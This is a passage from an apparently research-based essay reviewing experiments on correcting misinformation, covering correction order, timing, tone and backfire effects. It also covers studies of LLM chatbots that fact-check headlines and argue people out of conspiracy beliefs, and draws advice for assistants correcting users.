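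Swire-Thompson and colleagues' results fit this pattern, though less dramatically. In one of their experiments, participants rated their belief in the claim about alcohol and sleep, and also said whether they would advise a friend with insomnia against drinking before bed. Correction improved both kinds of answer. But after setting aside stable differences between people, whether and how participants had seen a claim corrected accounted for 26% of the variation in their beliefs and only 11% in inferences such as the advice to a friend. Part of the gap may be noise, since an answer about a friend depends on more than one belief.

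Conclusions that people reach on their own may be especially hard to correct. In *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, Rich and Zaragoza compared news reports that stated a false explanation with reports that only implied it. According to Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation*, a correction had less effect on readers who had inferred a son's guilt from hints than on those who had read outright that he was a suspect. The difference remained with a stronger correction.

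It therefore seems sensible for an assistant to name the conclusions that depended on the false claim. None of these experiments tested this on its own, so the advice is inferred from the effects that false claims still have after ordinary corrections. For the antibiotics user, those conclusions include that they should request antibiotics and that any tablets left over from last year would help.

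The assistant should name only conclusions that lose their support, and it may need to say what remains true. In Swire-Thompson and colleagues' last experiment, participants who had read only refuted myths about a topic later rated true statements about it lower than participants who had read nothing. The researchers suspect the test may have encouraged this by mixing the refuted myths with new statements on the same subject. Still, a user shouldn't leave a conversation about flu thinking that antibiotics are useless for everything.

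### Fact first, myth first or a sandwich

Advice on how to order a correction has been more confident than the evidence warrants. Some researchers recommend starting with the fact so that it frames what follows. Others prefer to start with the myth so that the reader notices the conflict and finishes on the truth. The "truth sandwich" states the fact, then the myth, then the fact again, on the theory that people remember best what comes first and last.

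König (2023), in *Debunking nutrition myths*, gave 302 people either a truth sandwich about one of three nutrition myths or a general text on healthy eating. Those who read a sandwich agreed less with the myth it corrected. The sandwiches worked, but König didn't compare them with corrections in another format, so any other clear correction might have worked as well.

The table summarises experiments that did compare orders. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* (2025) supplies the cancer results.

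| Source | Participants and topic | Orders compared | Result for belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swire-Thompson and colleagues | 588 US adults, climate change | Myth first, fact first, fact only | No overall difference |
| Swire-Thompson and colleagues | 1,002 students on an online climate course | Myth first, fact first | No difference |
| Swire-Thompson and colleagues | 99 online workers, several topics | Myth first, fact first, fact only | No difference immediately |
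| Swire-Thompson and colleagues | 197 undergraduates, the same topics | Myth first, fact first, fact only | Myth first slightly better than fact first after one to three weeks |
| *The truth sandwich format* | 1,046 people in two experiments, cancer | Myth first, sandwich | No difference immediately or after two weeks |
| Tulin and colleagues | 752 Dutch participants, a health claim | Myth first, sandwich | The sandwich did not correct the belief |

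The differences between orders are small compared with the effect of making a correction at all. In the experiment with 197 undergraduates, the largest one accounted for 2% of the variation in belief. When the comparison included uncorrected claims, the figure was 28%.

The order made a larger difference on one question in the climate experiment, which asked what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The correction gave the figure as 97%. People who had read the fact first answered 89% on average, while those who had read the myth first answered 77%. Swire-Thompson and colleagues treat this as weak evidence because it rests on a single question, but they suggest that a short, memorable fact may be worth putting first.

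The cancer experiments are the cleanest test of the truth sandwich. The *Supplementary Materials for Truth Sandwich* show that the two corrections in each pair used essentially the same passages, except that the sandwich moved the passage containing the false claim from the beginning to the middle. Both versions worked well, so the order of the passages seems to matter much less than their content.

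Tulin and colleagues found that readers of the sandwich thought better of the fact-checkers' intentions and were the least resistant to reading more fact-checks. A sandwich might therefore suit a user who distrusts the assistant's motives, but the experiment tested only one health claim, and the sandwich did not achieve its main purpose.

In a conversation, the user has usually stated the myth already, so even a reply that opens with the fact comes after it. The assistant can choose whichever order answers the user most directly, which means starting with "yes" or "no" if the user has asked whether something is true. Challenger and colleagues' results give this some support. Six or more days later, the question-and-answer posters did slightly better than the fact-first posters, but only on myths that people had believed very strongly.

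### Before, during or after the claim

An assistant can correct a false belief the user already holds only after the fact. When the assistant introduces a false claim itself, for instance by summarising an article that contains one, it could warn the user in advance, correct the claim as it comes up, or wait until the user has read it.

In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues tested these options in two experiments with a total of 2,683 people, who rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false headlines. A "true" or "false" tag appeared just before each headline, alongside it or just after the participant had rated it, while a control group saw no tags. Everyone rated the same headlines again a week later. In that second round, tags shown afterwards reduced misclassification by 25.3% compared with the control group, and tags shown alongside reduced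 it by 8.6%. Tags shown beforehand increased it by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced it by 5.7% in the other.

These percentages combine mistakes about true and false headlines, and much of the advantage of showing tags afterwards came from the true ones. On a scale from 1 to 4, tags shown after false headlines lowered belief in them by 0.12 points and tags shown alongside lowered it by 0.08, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Tags shown beforehand did not significantly lower belief. For false claims, then, the experiments give a good reason not to rely on advance warnings, but only a weak reason to place a correction after the claim rather than beside it.

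Evidence on attitudes also counts against advance warnings. *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation* (van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 657 and 427 participants, in which corrections after reading reduced a false claim's effects on attitudes and intentions, while warnings beforehand made no significant difference. An assistant summarising a flawed article should therefore correct each false claim where it appears, even if it has already said that the article contains errors. A standing notice that the assistant can make mistakes is even vaguer and probably does little.

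Brashier and colleagues think that a tag shown afterwards works as feedback on a judgment the reader has just made. An assistant that tutors students could therefore let them answer before correcting them. Given Chan and colleagues' findings, though, it should avoid asking students to defend a wrong answer first. Brashier and colleagues also suggest that a longer delay might help, since delayed feedback sometimes improves learning. But in Walter and Tukachinsky's pooled results, corrections were weaker when more time had passed, so an assistant has no good reason to delay a correction.

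### Polite or blunt

Assistants often soften corrections with praise, apologies or phrases such as "you may be right, but". Experiments give little sign that this makes a correction more or less effective. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, corrections worked equally well whether their tone was uncivil, affirming or neutral, and whether they seemed to come from an algorithm or another user. Martel and colleagues likewise found little difference between hedged and direct wording. *You don't have to tell a story!* compared story-like corrections with factual ones in three experiments and found no general need for storytelling, though it is a popular suggestion.

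An assistant can therefore be brief and direct without expecting the correction to be less effective, but it shouldn't be rude. People in a survey experiment generally read what they are given, while a user who feels insulted can close the window. The assistant should use phrases like "I might be wrong" only when it is unsure, and say what it is unsure about, because the user can't tell polite hedging from real doubt.

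A system's perceived reliability may matter more than its politeness. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, found that people's existing beliefs biased their reactions to an automated fact-checker, but less so when they learned it was 97% accurate. An assistant can't honestly quote such a figure unless someone has measured its accuracy on similar questions, but it can still give the user a reason or a source to check.

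### The antibiotics reply in full

A full correction for the user who wants antibiotics could read as follows:

> No, antibiotics can't have cured your flu, because a virus causes flu and antibiotics only work against bacteria. Most people recover from flu within a week or two, so you would probably have got better without them. They may have helped if you had a bacterial infection as well as flu, or instead of it. But last year's recovery isn't a reason to ask for antibiotics now, or to take leftover ones. It's worth asking your doctor whether an antiviral would suit you, ideally within two days of your first symptoms. You need medical help quickly if you have trouble breathing, or if you start to recover and then get worse, because you may have a complication, and some complications do need antibiotics.

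The sentence opens by denying what the user said. A user could accept a general statement like "Antibiotics don't cure flu" and still think their own case was an exception. The second half of the sentence gives the reason, which the user can also apply to colds and other viral illnesses.

The sentence about recovering within a week or two is the factual alternative. It explains why the user got better after taking the tablets, the experience that made the false claim convincing. The sentence includes "probably" because the assistant has no record of the illness.

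By mentioning a possible bacterial infection, the assistant guards against making a false correction of its own. The doctor may have prescribed the antibiotics for a good reason, and the user may have misremembered the illness as flu. If the assistant left this out, the user might also conclude that the doctor made a mistake, which the assistant has no grounds to suggest.

The assistant then withdraws the conclusions that depended on the claim. A user who accepts that antibiotics don't work on flu may still take last year's leftover tablets out of habit, so the assistant mentions the tablets too.

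The suggestion about antivirals belongs in the reply because the user came for help with an illness, and a correction alone wouldn't give them any. The experiments on factual alternatives don't directly support the suggestion, because it replaces the user's plan rather than their explanation of the past.

The final warning helps keep the user from applying the correction too broadly. Without it, a user who has just learned that antibiotics were the wrong treatment for flu might refuse them later for pneumonia, which can follow flu and is sometimes bacterial.

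## When a correction makes things worse

If the flu patient now refuses antibiotics for everything, they have applied the correction too broadly. Many people who correct others for a living fear the opposite result, a backfire, in which people believe the false claim more strongly than if no one had corrected them. Nibat, Trendel and colleagues surveyed 301 managers for *Familiarity backfire effects?* and found that 69% had heard that correcting a false story about a company might backfire. Most were worried about it. An assistant with the same worry might leave mistakes uncorrected.

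Researchers have proposed three ways a correction could backfire. People may defend a claim harder when the correction threatens their politics or another part of their identity. Repeating a myth to deny it may make it more familiar, and familiar claims tend to seem truer. A long list of arguments may tire or irritate people, so they fall back on the simpler myth.

### Threatened identity

The best-known evidence comes from *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010). American undergraduates read mock news articles containing a misleading political claim, and some, picked at random, also read a paragraph correcting it. All of them then rated how much they agreed with the claim. The table shows the percentage who agreed without and with the correction.

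| Claim | Conservatives | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had banned weapons just before the 2003 invasion (tested in 2005) | 32% without, 64% with | 22% without, 13% with |
| The same claim, reworded (2006) | Belief fell | No clear change |
| President Bush's tax cuts raised government revenue (2006) | 36% without, 67% with | 31% without, 28% with |
| President Bush banned stem cell research (2006) | Belief fell | Belief fell among centrists but not among liberals |

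Nyhan and Reifler suggest that conservatives argued in their heads against the unwelcome correction and ended up with more reasons for their belief than they started with. The students' distrust of the press can't easily explain the result, because a reader who distrusts a correction should ignore it, not become surer of the original belief. Whether the article was attributed to the *New York Times* or Fox News also made no detectable difference in the 2006 experiments.

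The evidence for both backfires comes from few people, though. The 2005 experiment included 33 conservatives and the tax experiment 60, so the first doubling came from a handful of students. When Nyhan and Reifler tested the Iraq claim again, the correction worked on conservatives. In a further analysis, they found that it failed among conservatives who considered Iraq the country's most important problem, but that group included only eight students to the right of center.

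The wording may also have contributed to the backfire. The 2005 question was whether Iraq had large stockpiles that Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed just before American troops arrived. The correction included Saddam's decision in the 1990s to destroy chemical weapons, which a student could have read as partial support for that claim. The 2006 version left the destruction of weapons out of both the correction and the question, and the backfire disappeared. Nyhan and Reifler list the simpler question as one possible reason, along with the Bush administration's move away from weapons as its justification for the war. Wording alone wouldn't explain why only conservatives reacted this way, unless they were more likely to read the correction as support for the claim.

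*The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2016) later reported a much larger test, with five experiments, more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, many of them chosen because they divide Americans politically. Participants read misleading statements by politicians from both main parties, along with corrections. No correction triggered a backfire. According to Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. For each group's remaining issues, the corrections had no detectable effect.

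An earlier draft, covering 36 issues and 8,100 people, reported one backfire (Poynter, 2016), which concerned the same claim about Iraqi weapons. If that backfire was real, it seems specific to that claim and how researchers asked about it, rather than typical of how conservatives respond to corrections.

More recently, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) revived the idea. In the study, 336 Americans discussed defense spending with a chatbot that argued for a cut, argued for an increase or stayed neutral. The paper reports that people whose values clashed with the chatbot's often hardened their views. But 12 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot arguing for a cut favored an increase, compared with 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one, a difference that could easily be chance.

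The result for liberals is weaker still. Wise and colleagues write that over half of them resisted the chatbot that argued for an increase, but that figure appears to include people who didn't change their minds. Only 11% moved towards lower spending, slightly fewer than the 13% who did so after a neutral conversation. The chatbots were also trying to change a policy preference, not to correct a fact. A user may reasonably keep a preference after hearing the other side, so a developer can learn little from this resistance about what happens when an assistant corrects a date or a dosage.

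### Changes that the correction didn't cause

People's answers to the same question vary from one occasion to the next. If a researcher asks people how strongly they believe a claim, corrects it and asks again, some will give a higher rating the second time whatever the correction did. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, measured how much of the apparent backfire this variation could explain.

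In two experiments, 388 and 532 Americans rated their belief in 42 claims, 21 false and 21 true, from 0 to 10. The claims ranged from the politically charged, such as a common misconception about the gender pay gap, to the trivial, such as that the British spread Marmite is mostly meat. One group learned straight after each rating whether the claim was true or false, and why, while a control group got no such feedback. Everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

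In the first experiment, an average of 12.7% of people who saw a correction raised their rating of a false claim by at least two points, compared with 24.0% in the control group. The correction roughly halved the share of people whose belief rose. Without the control group, the same result would look like a backfire in one person out of eight. No claim in either experiment had a significantly higher share of these increases with a correction than without one.

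Some of the control group's increase may have come from seeing the claims twice, which would make the corrections look more effective than they were. To allow for this, Swire-Thompson and colleagues also compared people's beliefs three weeks after a correction with the control group's first ratings. Belief was still clearly lower among those who had read the corrections. The only exception was a claim about Marmite in one of the two experiments, and that difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the number of claims tested.

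The claims that seemed to backfire most were those that the control group rated least consistently. Differences in consistency accounted for 37% of the variation in apparent backfire between claims in the first experiment and 53% in the second. Claims that people thought important or believed strongly were no more likely to backfire, although the identity explanation predicts that they would be. In an earlier review of 31 studies, the same research group found that 81% of reported backfires came from single-question measures, which are usually less reliable, though these made up only half of all the measures.

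These correlations are approximate because they are based on only 21 claims. The participants were ordinary online workers, so the experiments provide little evidence about committed conspiracy theorists. But the students in the original experiments weren't committed conspiracy theorists either, and if the effect is confined to an extreme minority, it gives an assistant no reason to avoid correcting most users.

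### Repeating the myth

The case against repeating a myth goes back to a study of a flyer about the flu vaccine. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) describes how three researchers showed people a list of "myths vs. facts". Half an hour later, the readers misremembered many of the myths as facts, and they viewed the vaccine less favorably than people who had never seen the flyer. Swire-Thompson and colleagues report that a version containing only facts increased people's intention to get vaccinated. The study was influential, and some guides advised against mentioning the myth at all, but the researchers never published the study, so its methods are hard to judge.

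Later tests have mostly not found that corrections backfire. One group compared the same flyer with other formats and found that a week later it had reduced misconceptions the most, while a version that left out the myths had reduced them the least. In 2017 another team reported that three ways of debunking vaccine myths had failed and showed signs of backfiring, but *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, a repeat of that study, did not reproduce the backfire.

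Nibat and colleagues list 15 earlier studies, of which six reported that corrections backfired by making the myth more familiar and two had mixed results. In some of the six, however, every group received a correction. These studies show that people can misremember a myth as true after reading that it is false, but not that they would have been better off without the correction.

Nibat and colleagues then ran five studies of their own, with 4,337 participants, using false stories about companies. In the first, repetition did make stories more believable. People rated a story's accuracy at 2.40 on a scale from 1 to 4 if they had seen it before, compared with 2.24 if it was new. But a "false" label on a repeated story lowered the rating to 1.81, a much larger change than repetition had caused. A "disputed" label lowered it only to 2.22, which just cancelled the effect of repetition. This is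 another reason for an assistant to say plainly that a claim is false.

### Denying something nobody had claimed

Repeating a myth to correct it should be riskiest when people have never heard the myth, because the correction then introduces it. Ecker and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,718 participants, using claims that few people knew. The corrections gave only the claim and the word "FALSE", with no explanation to help people remember the verdict. A week later, participants answered questions whose answers would depend on whether they believed the claims.

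In the first experiment, people who had seen only the corrections relied slightly more on the false claims in their reasoning than people who had seen nothing. The second experiment repeated this comparison with more people, and the averages were almost identical, at 4.99 and 5.01. In the third, the corrections reduced reliance on the claims, but made no difference when participants had to memorise a pattern of dots while reading. Together, the experiments gave substantial evidence against a backfire effect, although labelling a claim "false" without explanation often had no lasting benefit.

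A correction can plant the idea it denies if people can't see why anyone would make it. In one experiment, people who read that a car was "not blue", when nobody had said it was, relied more on the idea that it was blue than people who had read nothing about its color. The effect was no longer statistically significant in a follow-up with a wider range of stories. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* that a seemingly pointless denial makes readers suspect an unstated reason to believe what it denies.

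To test more natural denials, Prike and colleagues wrote news reports about unexplained events. In one, a football club leaves its star player out of an important match, and the chairman says the reason is not a failed drug test. In two experiments, with 276 and 604 participants, such denials did not significantly increase reliance on the denied cause, immediately or after a week. The second experiment dropped the football story because the researchers thought readers would doubt the chairman. For a third experiment, they deliberately chose stories in which readers were likely to doubt the denial, and found some mixed evidence that the denials backfired.

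The most plausible remaining danger is an unprompted denial that readers have some reason to distrust. Suppose a user asks for a short biography of a local surgeon, and the assistant adds that there is no evidence the surgeon ever committed insurance fraud. The user, who had no such suspicion, may now wonder why the assistant mentioned fraud. The assistant should leave the denial out unless the accusation is already public and matters to the user. If the user asks about the accusation, the assistant can name it and deny it without much risk.

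Even when a correction is necessary, one mention of the myth is normally enough. Ecker and colleagues advise against repeating it further, because repetition makes the myth more familiar without making the correction clearer. They also warn that a denial can leave people with unwanted associations even if they believe it. For example, an official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax" may convince people that no tax is coming, but still leave them thinking of climate policy as a matter of taxes.

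The popular worry that too many arguments will make a correction backfire deserves less weight than it gets. Chan and colleagues found a link between detailed corrections and persistent false beliefs, but corrections still reduced belief on average, so this was not a backfire. None of the corrections of the 21 claims backfired either. They ran to about 60 words, with two or three sentences of explanation and a named source. Most replies an assistant would give are within the length tested, though a list of twelve objections is not, and an assistant has reason to avoid such a list anyway because the user has to read it.

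### False corrections and vague verdicts

People's willingness to accept corrections also makes wrong corrections dangerous. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, tested this with 2,159 Americans and 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw a fact-check by ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of OpenAI's chatbot, with each headline. Others saw fact-checks by people, chose whether to open ChatGPT's, or saw none. Half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

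ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and gave uncertain answers about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, identifying three as true, calling four false and giving uncertain answers about 13. Compared with people who saw no fact-checks, those who had to view ChatGPT's were 12.8 percentage points less likely to believe the true headlines it called false and 9.1 points more likely to believe the false headlines it gave uncertain answers about.

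These effects come from four and two headlines respectively, so their exact size is uncertain, but they matter for the overall result. DeVerna and colleagues measured how well people told true headlines from false ones by subtracting the share of false headlines they believed from the share of true headlines they believed. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered this score by 4.5 points, a change that was not statistically significant, and the six headlines account for about 3.5 of those points.

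Human-written fact-checks raised the score by 18 points. Nearly all of the gain came from greater belief in true headlines, while belief in false ones hardly changed. ChatGPT could offer little of this benefit because it confirmed so few true headlines. An assistant that concentrates on catching falsehoods may therefore miss much of the benefit of fact-checking. When a user asks whether a surprising but true claim is right, confirming it with evidence may do more good than debunking another false claim.

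Neither harm is a backfire. When ChatGPT called true claims false, people believed them less, as they normally do after a correction. Its uncertain answers didn't correct anything. They often began with "It is possible that" and then said that ChatGPT had no information on whether the event had happened. A reader in a hurry could take the opening as mild support. That may be why belief rose, but it is only a guess, since the experiment didn't compare different ways of expressing uncertainty.

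In one study, participants who chose to open ChatGPT's fact-checks were more likely to believe false headlines, even those ChatGPT had correctly called false. They may have opened the fact-checks more often for headlines they already found believable, so this doesn't show that the fact-checks misled them. Giving participants the option to see fact-checks made almost no difference to how well they told true headlines from false ones.

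ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and it often had no information about the news it was judging. A current assistant that can search the web should confirm more true headlines and be unsure less often, so the overall result may not hold for it. But a wrong verdict could well affect readers as much as before, or more, since people have more reason to trust a checker that is usually right. Newer models still reject many true premises when developers tell them to check everything.

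Accurate corrections might do subtler harm by making people suspicious of true information. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The Chilean fact-checks lowered trust in the news generally, which is not the same as lowering belief in particular true reports. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found lower ratings for true statements after refuted myths, but the design of the test may have caused this. Withholding corrections on these grounds would be a mistake, but an assistant that has just refuted several claims in an article could also point out which of the others are sound.

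### What an assistant should change

An assistant doesn't need to check a user's politics before correcting a factual mistake. If the user believes that a tax cut paid for itself, the correction may fail to persuade them, but it is unlikely to strengthen the belief. The assistant can also name the claim it rejects. Under the earlier rule for deciding when to question a premise, the risk of backfire would be another reason not to question a false one, but the evidence suggests that this risk is usually small enough to ignore.

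There is much stronger evidence that correcting a true premise does harm. An assistant should therefore take care to judge the premise correctly, rather than soften or withhold a verdict it has good evidence for.

When it can't reach a verdict, it should say so in words that a reader can't mistake for support. Suppose a user asks whether their city has banned gas stoves, and the assistant finds nothing either way. "It's possible that the council passed a ban, but I can't confirm it" puts the claim first and the doubt second. A safer reply would be:

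> I don't know. I found no report of a ban, but I couldn't open the council's recent decisions, so I can't rule it out. The council's website should list any new rules on gas stoves.

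## Correcting a user who disagrees

Suppose the user who asked for antibiotics rejects the assistant's correction. They write that they had a fever for three days last year, started the tablets and felt fine two days later, and that this can't be a coincidence. An objection may show that the assistant was wrong, so it should recheck its answer. In this case the correction still stands, so the assistant has to decide how to defend it and for how long.

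The most relevant evidence comes from experiments in which language models argued with people about conspiracy theories. Few users hold their mistakes that firmly, so in that respect the participants were harder to correct than most users. But they had also signed up for a study and mostly stayed to the end, which made correcting them easier.

### Arguing with conspiracy believers

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarized each answer in one statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model was then given each participant's reasons and rating and instructed to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. After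 three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated the statement again. A control group talked to the model about an unrelated topic. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

The conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversation did in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in a second. In the first experiment, belief fell by about 21% among people who had discussed their theory and by 1% in the control group. Follow-ups with participants from that experiment after 10 days and two months found no significant change from the level right after the conversation.

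Belief fell less among people who cared most about their theory. Among those who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief still fell by 5.8 points more than in the control group. People with greater trust in AI and institutions changed their minds more.

These averages can make a single conversation seem more effective than it is. In the first experiment, only 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale. Even if an assistant argues as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, most firm believers will probably still believe their theory after the conversation.

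### The paper's own correction

In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about problems the journal is still examining. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the paper and its published analysis code had applied the participant screening rules inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had left extraneous spliced rows in the public dataset. Costello and colleagues investigated after learning that some of the paper's figures were hard to reproduce, and they reported the causes to the journal. They also supplied a corrected analysis, which they said matched the original in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

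The corrected data appeared on 29 September 2026 in the public record *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. After the revised screening, 748 participants remain in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Of these, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation; the original paper reported 2,190 believers. The record's summary still gives a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. *Science* does not appear to have published a final correction by early December 2026, so the more exact figures above, taken from the original paper, are provisional.

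The evidence for the immediate effect doesn't come from this dataset alone. Brendan Nyhan, whose early experiments with Reifler had seemed to show corrections backfiring, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, 2026). The original team has also replicated the effect with new participants, as described below. The two-month result has less support because most follow-up studies measured belief only at the end of the conversation.

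### What makes the conversations work

The conversations could have worked because the AI seemed neutral, because it was polite, because it wrote a great deal, or because it answered each person's own evidence. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature at a time. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants in eight groups.

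| Change to the original conversation | Participants | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 333 | 10.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| AI had instructions to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Participants thought of the exchange as a debate | 131 | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |
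| The statement that participants rated left out their own evidence | 164 | 13.3 |
| Participants rated their belief before elaborating on their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |

Only the group without evidence differed credibly from the original conversation. In that group, the AI still said the theory was false, but it then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other groups.

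An earlier version of the paper, *Just the facts*, had 1,297 participants in the same eight groups and described the result when the AI gave no evidence as a null effect. In the revised version, belief fell by a statistically significant 3.8 points in that condition, but some of the fall may not have been caused by the AI's arguments. The experiment had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic, and in a second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points in such a group.

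The other groups were too small for the experiment to reliably detect differences of less than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half the effect of the original conversation. Politeness or apparent neutrality may therefore help somewhat, though neither is essential.

The short replies still averaged nearly 200 words. The AI wrote an average of 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, made about a third fewer factual claims, and cut much of the rapport-building. An assistant can safely drop the padding, but the result doesn't show that two-sentence replies would work as well.

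The second experiment, with 903 participants and a newer model, GPT-5.2, tested whether people need a conversation. A full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a single message written for that person lowered it by 11.8 points. After accounting for the change in the control group, the single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. The plausible range is 58% to 101%, so further rounds may add a good deal or nothing.

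Simply telling a user that a claim is wrong works much less well than fact-checking it with them. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Conversations in which an AI fact-checked a participant's own claim reduced confidence in it more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. Whether the AI tailored its arguments to the participant's information or to their values made no significant difference. The participants who had denied the election result most strongly changed their views the most, although they also had the most room to change.

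Together, these results suggest that a disagreeing user mainly needs an answer to the reason they gave, and that one good answer produces most of the effect. But the results don't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of evidence in general. The group without evidence lost facts, sources and precise claims at once, as the researchers acknowledge, and nobody in *Just the Facts* received a general rebuttal of the same quality.

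### Whether it matters that the corrector is a machine

People don't seem to listen to an AI just because they think it has no side to take and no opinion of them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with 955 people, who each exchanged two rounds of messages with GPT-4o. Some were told they were talking to an AI, and others that they were talking to an expert. The label made no significant difference to how much their beliefs changed, and neither did giving the model a more human style of conversation.

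Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points. About half of the participants discussed another kind of belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Their belief fell by only 5 points, which may be closer to what an assistant can expect with an everyday misconception. However, participants weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, since the second group consisted of people who had not named a conspiracy theory.

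A later experiment contradicts the finding about labels. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Relative to a control group, participants' belief fell by 7.9 points when they knew the chatbot was an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought it was a person, such as a journalist or a student. Participants also saw the AI as less neutral and as more of a threat to their freedom to decide for themselves, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

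Part of the gap may be because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. These people resembled the rest in age, education and initial belief, but people who doubt a cover story may also be harder to persuade, and excluding them would then make the human label look more persuasive. Boissin and colleagues got the same result with and without such people. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because health matters more to people personally, or because the public has grown warier of chatbots. Neither experiment can show which explanation is right.

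An assistant can't honestly claim to be a person, but it can try to avoid seeming partisan, which appears to matter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that people who had reason to think a model was politically biased found it less persuasive. They were also about a fifth of a standard deviation less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

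Corrections also reach people who are only reading along. *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections* (Tang, Burston and colleagues, 2025) showed a simulated Reddit thread to 1,576 parents whose children were not fully vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. In the thread, someone claimed that the HPV vaccine causes autoimmune disease, and either a bot called "AI_checker" or an ordinary user posted a correction with the same wording.

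Parents then rated the claim on a scale where 5 was the most accurate belief. Those who had seen no thread averaged 3.26, those who saw the bot's correction 3.53 and those who saw the user's correction 3.34. Only the bot's correction improved accuracy significantly compared with seeing no thread. But the two corrections did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that bots correct people better than humans do. Only about half the parents correctly remembered who had posted the correction.

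In other versions of the thread, someone answered the correction with a new objection: children aren't having sex, so they don't need the vaccine yet. Tang and colleagues found that, from then on, no correction from anyone made a significant difference, and that a bot which answered the new objection did no better than one which repeated its first reply. The averages suggest that this is weaker evidence against answering the user's reasons than it seems. Parents who saw a second correction still scored between 3.42 and 3.50 on the autoimmune claim, so much of the apparent gain may have survived. The new objection had also done no measurable harm that a correction could undo, since parents who saw it go unanswered scored 3.60 on it, compared with 3.58 for parents who had seen nothing. None of these parents had made the objection themselves, so the result is little guide to how users respond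 when their own objections are answered.

### When little is known yet

Many conspiracy theories begin in the first days after a shocking event, when facts are scarce. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within two weeks of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first event and 1,042 about the second. Some talked to a Google Gemini model that argued against their view, some read a list of 15 checked facts about the event, and some talked to the model about cats and dogs.

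In both experiments, the conversation about the event lowered belief by about 7 points more than the one about pets. It also lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list of facts, so the list did only about one point better than the conversation about pets. This is the best sign so far that answering a person's own reasons does more than presenting a general set of facts, although the conversation was also longer and more engaging than the list.

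Little was known about Trump's attacker, so the model relied less on evidence than it did in conversations about older theories. It put more weight on how much was still unknown, on checking sources and on asking people what would support their suspicion. For example, it distinguished incomplete information from a deliberate cover-up. In the Kirk case, where more was known, it argued much as it did about older theories. The researchers didn't assign these approaches at random, so the results don't show which worked.

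Trust in the official explanation rose after conversations about Kirk's death but not after those about the first attempt on Trump's life, for which hardly any official explanation existed. In follow-up surveys one to two months later, people who had discussed the Trump attempt were less suspicious about a second attempt, but people who had discussed Kirk's death were no less suspicious about a later mass shooting.

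In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered, possibly because it was relying on training data from before his death. This false correction concerned the most basic fact in the discussion, so a user who knew better would have had good reason to distrust everything else the model wrote. An assistant needs to search for current reports before it contradicts anyone about a recent event.

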